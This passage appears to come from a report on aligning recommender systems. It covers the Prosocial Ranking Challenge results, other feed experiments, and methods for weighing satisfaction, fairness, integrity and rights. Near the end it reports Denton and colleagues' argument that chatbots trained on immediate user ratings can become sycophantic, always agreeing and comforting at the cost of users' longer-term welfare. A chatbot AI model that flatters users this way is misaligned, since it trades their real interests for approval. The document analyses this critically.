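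The act has some defences against this. Companies must assess the risk of harm to free expression, so they are also accountable for removing too much. In *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the European Commission announced that Meta would make it easier for people on Facebook and Instagram to challenge its moderation decisions as well as to report posts. But that does little for creators whose videos the company has demoted without telling them.

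TikTok's case is a good test of the objection because every video the investigators chose was lawful. Officials stressed that they were not asking for removals. Dispersion is milder than removal, since a video that TikTok withholds from someone who has just seen five like it can still reach other people. But dispersion can still do harm. Software that detects videos about weight and sadness will also flag videos about recovering from anorexia or losing a parent. A creator who covers only those subjects could lose much of their audience, and viewers who find comfort in the videos would see fewer of them.

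Removing viewing time from the score avoids much of this problem. The change would apply equally to football, cookery and dieting, so neither TikTok nor the Commission would have to decide which lawful subjects people should see less often. That makes it a better remedy on free-expression grounds than stricter dispersion, even though it would also alter the feed for the many users who have no trouble with it.

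The Commission wants to write part of this approach into law. According to Martin, its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Unlike California's law, the proposal would restrict a feed's use of viewing time but still let it use a child's stated wishes, which fits the complaint about TikTok better. The word "solely" weakens the proposal, because a platform could technically comply by adding one quality term with a tiny weight to its ranking formula. Facebook's formula already contained quality terms alongside predicted engagement.

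## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: one change judged on several outcomes

A law that stops platforms from ranking by engagement alone doesn't determine what they should rank by instead. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley offered $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms, which expert judges would assess and researchers would test on real feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the results. (Jonathan Stray also led the paper that sets out the five frames.)

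The 9,386 participants were American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Each installed a browser extension that sent the first posts in a feed, usually up to 50, to the researchers' server before the posts appeared on the screen. The server could reorder, replace or add posts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platform's own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election.

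The researchers preregistered ten outcomes, naming them publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. The outcomes included political hostility, mental health, news knowledge and time on each platform. By measuring several outcomes, the researchers can check whether a feed that improves one makes another worse.

### Five rankings that don't predict clicks

Three of the rankings came from the contest. The researchers added the first two below, which use software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the researchers.

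- Uprank Bridging moves posts and comments up if they show traits such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moves them down for traits such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of a feed with posts that contradict party stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
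- Diverse Approval replaces posts about political or social issues with ones that both Republicans and Democrats should find valuable.
- Add News inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to topics the user already sees. They make up at most 15% of the feed.

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on both sides of a division value. Community Notes identifies these items from real ratings, but Diverse Approval uses a language model's estimates. The model estimates how an average Republican and an average Democrat would each rate a post from 1 to 5, and the lower rating becomes the post's score. A post with estimates of 5 and 2 scores 2 and fails, while one with 3 and 4 scores 3 and passes. The researchers didn't systematically check these estimates against the views of real partisans.

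The Jigsaw rankings judge wording instead. Uprank Bridging uses the average $B$ of six constructive traits. The version that also penalizes toxicity subtracts half of $P$, which covers fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage, and half of $T$, which covers insults, threats and similar attacks:

$$\text{score}=B-\tfrac{1}{2}P-\tfrac{1}{2}T$$

Suppose the columnist's angry remark includes a personal story and an argument, so that $B$ is 0.40, but $P$ is 0.50 and $T$ is 0.30. The caption of the beach photograph has a $B$ of 0.20, and its $P$ and $T$ are zero. Uprank Bridging ranks the remark first, by 0.40 to 0.20. With the penalties, the remark's score drops to zero and the photograph ranks first.

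Neither formula includes predicted likes or replies. But both only reorder a batch that the platform's algorithm has already chosen, so engagement still limits what people can see.

### Less polarization and a slightly worse experience

The researchers measured affective polarization by asking people to rate each party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side averaged about 40 points, and it narrowed by 1.5 points across all five rankings. An index that also covers how comfortable people are with friends from each party fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

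Stray and colleagues compare the reduction to undoing two and a half years of growth in the American gap, which has grown by about 0.6 points a year. The reduction is less than 4% of the gap. Part of it seems to come from people feeling cooler towards their own party and part from feeling warmer towards the other, though neither part is statistically significant by itself.

User experience got slightly worse, falling by 0.038 standard deviations on the Neely index. The index comes from an ongoing survey in which people report whether, in the past two weeks on each platform, they had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, experienced something that affected them negatively, or saw content they considered bad for the world. The researchers found no effect on mental health, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

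The table gives the change for each ranking compared with the control group, in standard deviations for the first two columns and minutes a day for the rest. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
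| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization and also harmed user experience the most. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news upsets people, and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones users valued. The second explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better than Add News, which deleted nothing. Some of the measured harm may also come from the index itself. Someone who reads an accurate report of a massacre could reasonably say they saw something bad for the world, and a feed with more news will produce more such answers.

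The evidence that user experience got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. One strict correction for testing ten outcomes requires a p-value below 0.005. Judging by the published estimates and their margins of error, the p-value is about 0.002 for user experience, which would meet that threshold, and about 0.02 for polarization, which would not. The estimates for all five rankings pointed towards less polarization, which is encouraging, but the rankings share one control group. If that group became more hostile by chance, all five would appear to reduce polarization.

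### How each frame judges the change

Whether Add News was aligned depends on whose intentions count. Its designers mainly wanted people to know more about the news, but its users did no better than the control group in a quiz on which of five recent headlines were true. Nobody asked users whether they wanted the added stories, a question Milli and colleagues did ask about tweets, and the Neely index is only a rough substitute for asking. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic was better aligned. It reduced polarization, which was its designers' aim, about as much as Add News did, without a detectable loss for users.

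The average result for news knowledge obscures a difference between Democrats and other participants that matters for fairness. Across the five rankings, knowledge fell by 0.147 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats and rose by 0.047 among Democrats, though the rise could easily be chance. User experience got worse mainly among Democrats. The researchers compared many subgroups, so some differences will be due to chance, but the knowledge gap is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. They didn't measure fairness to suppliers, such as how much attention small publishers lost to the 95 chosen outlets.

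An integrity team would learn little from these results, because the researchers didn't measure the prevalence of rule-breaking posts. They plan to report the toxicity of people's feeds in a companion paper. The rankings mostly acted on posts that had already passed the platforms' moderation, so the penalty for moral outrage usually demoted posts that broke no rule.

Under the well-being frame, the challenge found no clear average effect. Participants reported how often they had felt cheerful, calm or rested, and the average effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. In the large deactivation trial, leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, though on a different measure. The challenge's result is some of the best evidence so far on how ranking alone affects well-being. It concerns adults and political posts, so it can't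 be used to answer the question about teenagers and diet videos.

The researchers didn't measure effects on human rights either, and the five rankings differ most in this respect. Reordering leaves every post available to someone who keeps scrolling, but Diverse Approval replaced every post it recognized as political or social, hostile or not, starting a month before the election. A participant could have missed a friend's polite post supporting a candidate. The participant had agreed to some changes, but the friend hadn't. A platform that did this to everyone would have trouble showing that it had chosen the least intrusive way to reduce hostility.

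### Can a platform do better for society and for business?

A company is on the Pareto frontier between two goals if it can't do better on one without doing worse on the other. Companies often imply that their feeds are on this frontier, so any social improvement must cost them money. If X's ranking held people's attention for as long as possible, every replacement should have reduced the time people spent on X. Instead, that time rose on average by 0.32 minutes a day, from a base of around three minutes. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform is on the frontier.

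Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the paper's title. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that people welcomed a break. The researchers say they don't know why X was different.

The published average seems to come almost entirely from the two Jigsaw rankings. It matches the result for those two alone to within a thousandth of a minute on each platform, while a simple average of the five estimates for X is only about 0.13 minutes. The statistical model is probably the reason. It compares people who enrolled on the same day and had reached the same day of treatment by the same date. The control group's dates fit the two Jigsaw rankings, which began in September, but not the other three, which began in October. One of those three, Diverse Approval, cut time on X by about a sixth.

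The experiment also can't show that X itself could reduce polarization and gain users' time, because each participant's ranking applied to all three platforms. If the researchers exclude everyone who used X in the two weeks before treatment, the fall in polarization shrinks to 0.015 and is no longer significant, but it stays at 0.027 if they exclude only those who used X for more than five minutes a week. More time on a computer also doesn't necessarily mean more revenue. Still, the result gives X a good reason to run its own test and weakens any claim that healthier ranking must be bad for business.

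### What other feed experiments found

In earlier experiments, published in 2023, academics working with Meta gave some users chronological feeds during the 2020 election, removed reshared posts for others, and reduced posts from like-minded sources for a third group. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Facebook's emergency changes after the election reduced misinformation in its ordinary feed. This affects the comparison of what people saw in the chronological and ordinary feeds, but it doesn't establish that the studies missed an effect on polarization.

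A more likely reason for the null results is that these changes didn't single out hostile posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did, run on X with 1,256 participants in the summer of 2024. According to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as support for violence or for undemocratic practices, and any post with at least four counted as hostile.

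After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder than theirs did. The people who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while they scrolled, but not in the survey afterwards. Their use of X didn't change significantly.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 and suggest that such results may be replicable. The two figures measure slightly different things. The 1.5 is a change in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, which also narrows when they cool towards their own side, while the 2.1 is a change in warmth towards opponents only. Exposure also differed, as Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, while the Challenge's participants spent about 8.5 minutes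 a day on the three sites combined.

In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team calls the effects of a new algorithm permanent and "potentially compounding". Six months of treatment would be long enough for the novelty to wear off, and a platform could keep the new ranking indefinitely. But the effect after six months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after one week, so there is no sign yet that it compounds. Neither team measured how long the change lasts after users go back to the old feed.

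In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. The switch had no significant effect on affective polarization, so a study that measured only polarization would have missed the change in opinions.

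Switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions back. Users had begun to follow conservative activists the algorithm showed them, and kept seeing those accounts in the chronological feed. This may help explain Meta's null results, because those researchers tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 users on Bluesky, where outside researchers can build entire feeds. An engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% compared with a chronological feed before the 2024 election, and by nearly 80% after it. A third feed, which ranked the most prolific posters and toxic posts lower, reduced exposure to toxicity. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.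 The university's account reports no fall in users' own hostility towards the other party.

Bridging can also mislead people, and may make an angry country seem calm. In the simulated feeds of *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, engagement ranking made participants overestimate how normal it is to post moralized political content. A bridging algorithm reduced that content but made participants underestimate how normal some of it is.

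### Who stayed in the experiment

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. Just over half of those kept it for a week and entered the sample, but only 3,739 completed the last survey. The groups lost people at similar rates, so dropout is unlikely to have caused the differences between them. It is harder to apply the results to other people, because those who keep a researcher's software on their computer for months may react differently from those who delete it the same day.

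The sample was 62% Democratic and had more education than most Americans. Polarization fell almost equally among Democrats and others, so the party imbalance probably didn't produce the result. The researchers couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens, and they expect larger effects if a platform changes the ranking itself. They also expect politicians and journalists to write less hostile posts if the ranking stops rewarding hostility. The complaints from European parties after Facebook's 2018 change make that plausible. But people who write posts would also learn to imitate compassion and curiosity to score well with the classifier, and no user experiment of this kind can measure either change in what they write.

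### Who may decide that less polarization is better?

Stray and colleagues say they want to make political conflict more constructive without getting rid of it. A feeling thermometer doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. A gay couple who expect one party to annul their marriage, or a religious family who expect the other to close their school, may have good reasons for rating that party at 10 out of 100. And because polarization is measured as the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, a feed that made people despise both equally would get a perfect score.

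Another defence is that this hostility leads to worse things, such as violence or contempt for elections. The paper acknowledges that some scholars find little evidence for this. Support for political violence didn't fall in the experiment, though a change of 1.5 points may be too small to affect it.

A panel of academics judged the contest, and the research team chose the final five rankings. Participants agreed to "small changes" from researchers who said they were "trying to make a better user experience", without being told what the changes were. Such consent is reasonable for an experiment people can leave at any time, but it is a much weaker basis for changing the political feelings of everyone on Facebook. Keeping the present rankings isn't neutral either, since Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm, which nobody voted for, shifts opinions. Piccardi and colleagues made people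 colder towards their opponents about as easily as they made them warmer, so a company that wanted more hostility could use the same method.

William Brady, who led the Bluesky experiment, doesn't claim to know which attitudes people should have. He says the aim was only to reduce the influence of extreme users and "make feeds more representative", according to MediaCat's *Study*. That works as a defence of ranking prolific posters lower, but somebody still had to decide which posts were toxic.

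Users could also choose their own feeds. Members of the Challenge team are building feeds that people on Bluesky can select, and Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents Piccardi and colleagues' method as a step towards such control. Letting users choose answers the objection about consent, but people who enjoy political attacks have the least reason to pick a calmer feed. Researchers quoted in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* suggest that regulation may be necessary. However, a government that required less hostility between parties would stand to benefit, because much of the anger in any country is aimed at whoever governs it.

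A default that demotes insults and threats against anyone, with a published formula and a way to turn it off, is easier to justify than one tuned to a thermometer score, because people can accept a rule against insults without agreeing on how much they ought to like their opponents. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the experiment with Piccardi, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts. The Challenge's results give some support to that choice. Of the two rankings that clearly reduced polarization, the one that only reordered posts had no measurable downside for users.

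## Ways of deciding when the frames disagree

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could report ten outcomes side by side and leave readers to decide which mattered most, but a company has to choose one ranking to run. It can combine the outcomes in one score, maximize one outcome within limits on the others, put rights ahead of gains, review each measure for proportionality, or ask the people affected.

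Suppose a music-video service has tested three rankings. For each, it measured the share of users who were satisfied, the exposure gap (how far small artists' exposure fell short of what their relevance warranted), and the number of views per 10,000 that went to rule-breaking videos. All the numbers are invented.

| Ranking | Satisfied users | Exposure gap | Rule-breaking views per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
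| Hits | 80% | 40% | 10 |
| Mixed | 74% | 25% | 8 |
| Newcomers | 70% | 10% | 5 |

Someone who cares most about satisfaction would pick Hits, while a fairness researcher and an integrity team would both pick Newcomers.

An engineer proposes a fourth ranking, Trending, with 73% satisfied users, a gap of 28% and 9 rule-breaking views. It is worse than Mixed on all three measures, so the company can reject it without deciding which measure matters most. This works only if the company has measured everything relevant. If Trending were the only ranking that used no personal data, a privacy lawyer would want the company to reconsider it.

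### Adding up weighted scores

The company can give each measure a weight, add up the results and take the highest total. Here $a$ is the weight on the exposure gap and $b$ the weight on rule-breaking views:

$$\text{total}=\text{satisfaction}-a\times\text{gap}-b\times\text{rule-breaking views}$$

| Weights | Hits | Mixed | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.2,\ b=1$ | 62 | 61 | **63** |
| $a=0.1,\ b=1$ | **66** | 63.5 | 64 |

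Halving the weight on the gap changes the winner from Newcomers to Hits. Mixed comes last both times, and no positive weights can put it first. The average of Hits and Newcomers is 75% satisfaction, a gap of 25% and 7.5 rule-breaking views, which is at least as good as Mixed on every measure, so at least one of the two will always outscore Mixed. A company that wants Mixed as a compromise therefore can't select it by adjusting weights.

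Pinterest, where people save and share images, ranks its home feed by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, explain that engineers usually set such weights by hand, through experiments that often take weeks or months, and that managers then choose between the results without a clear view of what else was possible. Their system sets two of the weights for each request, choosing from 49 combinations. It also gives managers a curve of achievable trade-offs between saves and views of related images, and they can move along it by changing one setting. In a live test, the system raised "successful sessions", a core measure of engagement at Pinterest, by 0.13%.

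The curve makes the choice quicker and easier to see. But both axes measure forms of engagement, and the managers choose according to business priorities. Someone would have to measure fairness or well-being before either could appear on such a curve.

A company can also infer weights from easier judgments. Burke and colleagues suggest showing experts two sets of results at a time, asking which is better overall, and training a model on the answers. Stray and colleagues describe a study that treated Twitter's rarely used "see less often" button as a reliable sign of dislike and inferred the value of likes, shares and other actions from it. With either method, someone still has to decide which experts or which button to trust.

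The main weakness of weighting is that it turns a moral judgment into a number that few people ever see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found 30 ranking weights in the company's 2025 code release, all with a default value of zero, because X set the real values elsewhere. Outsiders could tell which reactions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. (The working weights that X published in August 2026 are a separate release.)

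### Maximizing one goal within limits

The company can maximize satisfaction and set limits on the other measures instead of assigning each one a weight. If the exposure gap may not exceed 30%, the company should choose Mixed, because Hits exceeds the limit and Mixed satisfies more people than Newcomers. If the limit is 20%, only Newcomers qualifies. It is also the only option that meets a limit of six rule-breaking views.

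Limits can therefore produce the compromise that weights could not. They are also easier to discuss, since people without technical training can argue about whether a 30% gap is acceptable but would struggle to say whether $a$ should be 0.1 or 0.2.

YouTube uses limits of this kind, which its engineers call guardrails. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which software looks for the smallest weights that keep each secondary measure above its minimum, and repeats the search regularly as the platform changes. The system still uses weights, but people choose the result they want and the software finds the weights that produce it.

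To test the guardrail system, the engineers changed a ranking model in a way they knew would reduce one secondary measure. The measure fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with the guardrail system, which is still more than the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes. Chang and colleagues call the measure only "a video property", so an outsider can't tell whether the guardrail protected viewers, creators or YouTube itself.

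It is hard to decide where to set the limit. In the example, lowering the maximum gap from 25% to 24% changes the choice from Mixed to Newcomers and lowers satisfaction by four points. A company also gets no credit for doing better than the limit requires. If it sets the limit at today's level, as YouTube appears to have done in its tests, it protects any unfairness that already exists.

Burke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which exclude any system that misses them, from soft constraints, which only affect how systems rank. Soft constraints avoid the sudden jump between 24% and 25%, but they again raise the question of how much each measure should count.

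### Putting rights before gains

Another rule is to rank the principles. The company first removes every option that violates a right, then compares the rest by their gains in satisfaction or revenue. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

For job adverts, the rule would put equal treatment of women and men first. A company couldn't use the extra cost of equal delivery as a reason to go back to unequal delivery, but it could use that cost to choose between two fair methods. In the housing tests, that would favour splitting the budget equally between groups, which had a wider reach than Meta's own system.

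But an equal split means sorting people openly by race. If one right supports that method and another counts against it, the "rights first" rule gives no way to choose between them.

The rule also works badly for harms that come in degrees. Suppose the music-video service treated reducing rule-breaking views as more important than everything else. It would then have to choose a ranking with 4.9 such views per 10,000 over Newcomers, even if that ranking satisfied only 20% of users. No large feed can eliminate the risk of spreading a threat, so in practice someone has to decide how much risk counts as a violation.

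A right can look much like a guardrail, but they differ in who may change them. A company can loosen its own guardrail after a bad quarter, but it has no authority to loosen a right. Stray and colleagues make the related point that, with voting, it may be important to set some rights that other people's preferences can't infringe.

### Reviewing a measure for proportionality

Human-rights lawyers allow a measure to limit a right to achieve some other gain if the measure passes the test described in the Myanmar case. They expect whoever wants the measure to justify it.

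X's 2025 code is a good subject for such a review. Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok, X's language model, can label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for tracking metrics, and nothing in the released code uses it for ranking. But the system can record how many posts with each label it showed, together with the viewer's user ID. This recording is off by default, but outsiders can't see whether X has switched it on.

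A fairness researcher might welcome these counts because they could show whether the feed favours one side, but a privacy lawyer would object that the counts give clues about each viewer's politics. If X only wants to check the overall balance, it could count the posts without the user IDs, so a reviewer would not need to weigh privacy against fairness. Checking whether some groups of viewers get one-sided feeds would take more data, though totals for large groups might be enough.

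Proportionality review's main strength is that it requires this search for a less intrusive alternative, which neither weights nor limits do. But the reviewer here needs to know facts such as whether the recording is on and which of X's other services read the logs, and Bekavac and Mayer could find neither in the release. EU law lets approved researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks, though it doesn't specifically mention source code.

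If no milder measure would work, the reviewer still has to weigh the intrusion against the benefit. There is no formula for that, so two careful reviewers can disagree. The process is also too slow for every small change to a ranking, so it suits larger decisions, such as whether to label people's politics at all.

### Asking the people affected

A company can ask the people affected by the choice to make it. A survey collects many quick answers, a panel follows a smaller group over time, and a deliberation gives people information and time to argue before they decide. Listeners and small artists might not be able to set a weight of 0.2, but they could discuss whether to accept a six-point drop in satisfaction to narrow the exposure gap from 40% to 25%.

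*A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) describes focus groups for Monasterium.net, an online archive of historical documents. The researchers chose 25 experts from over 70 candidates, covering the archive's staff and users, the people who supply documents, and others whom the recommendations affect indirectly. To draw out disagreements, they presented provocative statements, such as the claim that nobody needs to know why an item is recommended if it is relevant. They then used the discussions to plan the recommender's evaluation.

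*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) argues that designers should share power over the design and evaluation of recommender systems with users, suppliers and other affected people, not just consult them. This differs from giving users more settings, because someone who can adjust their own feed still has no say in what the settings are or how the company judges success.

The main weakness, as with the food-donation charity's vote, is that the result depends on who takes part. Burke and colleagues suggest interviewing people until new participants stop raising new values. This is a reasonable way to check that the list of values is complete, but it doesn't show how many people hold each value or whose values should prevail. People may also answer strategically. For example, Stray and colleagues note that creators have a reason to argue that their work is relevant to as many users as possible.

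A majority can also choose to harm a minority. A vote among Facebook's users in Myanmar in 2017 would probably have given the Rohingya little protection, so a platform needs to guarantee some rights before it holds a vote.

### Values as a common language

None of these methods works if the people deciding can't understand one another's concerns. Value-sensitive design, on which Stray and colleagues based their list, is meant to solve this by describing every concern as a value. Designers work out which people and values a system affects, study how those people understand and rank the values, and examine how technical features support or undermine those values. They repeat these steps as the system and its users change.

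Multistakeholder evaluation applies a similar idea to systems that already exist. In Burke and colleagues' version, evaluators identify the stakeholders, ask what they value, turn the answers into measures and, if necessary, combine the measures. For example, a musician may value having a community of listeners. The evaluators could count the people outside the musician's regular audience who heard a recommended song to the end, and divide by the size of that audience:

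$$\text{audience-building score}=\frac{\text{new listeners who finished a recommended song}}{\text{regular listeners}}$$

A folk singer with 200 regular listeners and 50 new ones scores 0.25. A star with a million regular listeners and 50,000 new ones scores 0.05, but has less reason to worry because most people already know the music. The score is still a proxy, since someone can finish a song and never play another by the same artist.

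In *Project HERMES*, the Slovak research institute KInIT tried value-sensitive design with an e-commerce company. Kompan (2026) describes the procedure in *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*. Participants used a scale of one to five to rate 31 values based on Stray and colleagues' list. The researchers used each group's top ten to write scenarios for three-hour workshops, then translated the discussions into norms, design requirements and technical solutions.

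Business staff in the study stressed the company's goals and efficiency, while outsiders stressed users' well-being, effects on society and ethical safeguards. Developers preferred values they could build into software, such as transparency, accuracy and explainability, and often struggled with broader social concerns. The developers' preference may matter most in practice, because a value that nobody can turn into a requirement is unlikely to end up in the ranking formula. The study was qualitative and covered only one company, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

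The project produced a checklist of 23 features. Kompan found six of them on the travel site Booking.com and five on the site of the bookseller Martinus.sk. Kompan marked some items "N/A" for both, including whether the company profiles people using sensitive information and whether it checks for discrimination against any group. Kompan says that assessing some features requires inside knowledge of the platform. Developers can use the checklist to discuss rights and fairness, but outsiders have trouble using it to check either.

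### Does calling rights "values" make them negotiable?

One objection to a common language is that it lists the right not to face threats alongside entertainment, so people can trade one for the other. *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* gives this objection some support. It defends the multistakeholder approach overall, but finds that researchers design and theorize these systems according to neoclassical welfare economics, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences.

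If a company adds up benefits and harms across users, a trivial benefit to enough people can outweigh a severe harm to a few, however heavily the company weights the harm. Suppose a change gives each of a million users a benefit of 0.01 points and exposes ten people to death threats, which the company counts as a loss of 500 points each. The gain is 10,000 points and the loss is 5,000, so the company makes the change. Raising the loss to 1,500 points per person would prevent this, but only until the service had more than 1.5 million users.

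Evaluators can list values without adding them up. Stray and colleagues treat some of the values they list as rights, meaning obligations to people, and the HERMES checklist includes a flat rule against using sensitive information to profile users. Rights can be traded against other values when someone combines the measures into one total, a step that Burke and colleagues consider optional.

The objection is stronger against questionnaires. If privacy came eleventh in a group's ratings, it would be missing from the top ten that shaped the HERMES workshops, though participants could still raise it themselves. The few people whose safety depends on privacy could easily have their ratings outweighed by everyone else's. A better procedure would settle rights first and ask people to rate only what remains. Proportionality review would still allow limits on rights, but a company would have to give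 reasons for each limit, which it doesn't have to do when it lowers a weight.

### Richer accounts of what people value

Other researchers think that better methods for combining preferences won't help much, because preferences are the wrong thing to combine. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the field for adopting assumptions from economics and treating people's preferences as uniform and fixed. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement in the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue in the market.

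Proponents of "thick models of value" argue that a recorded preference looks the same whether it came from ambition, social pressure or addiction. They think writing values down as plain text isn't enough either, because people offer slogans, and principles such as "the AI should be fun" don't settle hard cases. The models they propose record how a value guides someone's choices, what justifies it and how it relates to other values.

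One of their examples is a method in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when deciding, to get past answers like "pro-life" and "pro-choice". A similar interview could give a platform another way to find the considered preference of the reader who spends forty minutes on political quarrels.

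That would improve alignment, but it wouldn't decide between this reader and a small publisher who needs the clicks. The models also involve judgments about what counts as a value. One approach that Edelman and colleagues describe leaves out aims that are only a means to something else, and their example is acquiring wealth. A musician who wants a fair share of royalties might reasonably object, although an interviewer could instead record the musician's wish to make a living from music. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

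Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training chatbots on users' immediate ratings repeats recommender systems' mistake of ranking by clicks. Platforms later switched to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, and optimizing for that can make problems such as addiction worse. A chatbot that always agrees may comfort someone today but leave them less able to handle conflict. Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values, without imposing one fixed idea of a good life. Their paper reviews earlier research and doesn't test a new training method.

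### Reranking towards an editor's target

A publisher can also start from a public or editorial goal instead of users' preferences. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, present a method called NAILS for giving news categories a chosen share of recommendations. It multiplies the chance the model gives each article by a ratio, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

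$$\text{new chance}\propto\text{old chance}\times\frac{\text{target share of the category}}{\text{current share of the category}}$$

Suppose crime has 40% of recommendations and the editors want 20%, while politics has 10% and they want 20%. The ratios are 0.5 for crime and 2 for politics. A reader with a 0.30 chance of opening a crime story and a 0.10 chance of opening a political one now gets scores of 0.15 and 0.20, so politics comes first. For a keener crime reader, with chances of 0.50 and 0.05, the scores are 0.25 and 0.10, and crime stays on top. (These numbers are invented.)

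Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on past data from more than a million readers of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, with two targets. One was the mix of categories among the articles that editors had made available, and the other was an equal share for every category. The table shows how far individual readers' top ten articles were from each target, with zero for a perfect match. It compares the version of NAILS that always picks the highest-scoring articles with CaliRec, an earlier method that builds each reader's list to fit the target.

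| Target | No adjustment | NAILS at its best | CaliRec at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' mix | 3.80 | 3.42 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares | 4.87 | 3.16 | 0.03 |

CaliRec came much closer to the editors' mix for individual readers, but NAILS came closer for all readers combined, which is what it is designed to match. So an editor who wants every citizen to see some political news should prefer CaliRec, while one who wants politics to get its share of the paper's overall attention could use NAILS and still show crime readers most of the crime news they would otherwise get.

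Moving towards the editors' mix made both methods better at predicting which articles people clicked, so this goal didn't conflict with engagement. Moving towards equal shares generally made the predictions worse. Kruse and colleagues haven't tested NAILS on live readers, so its effect on what people read or learn is unknown. A target for categories also ignores quality, so an editor could fill the whole politics share with columnists' angry remarks.
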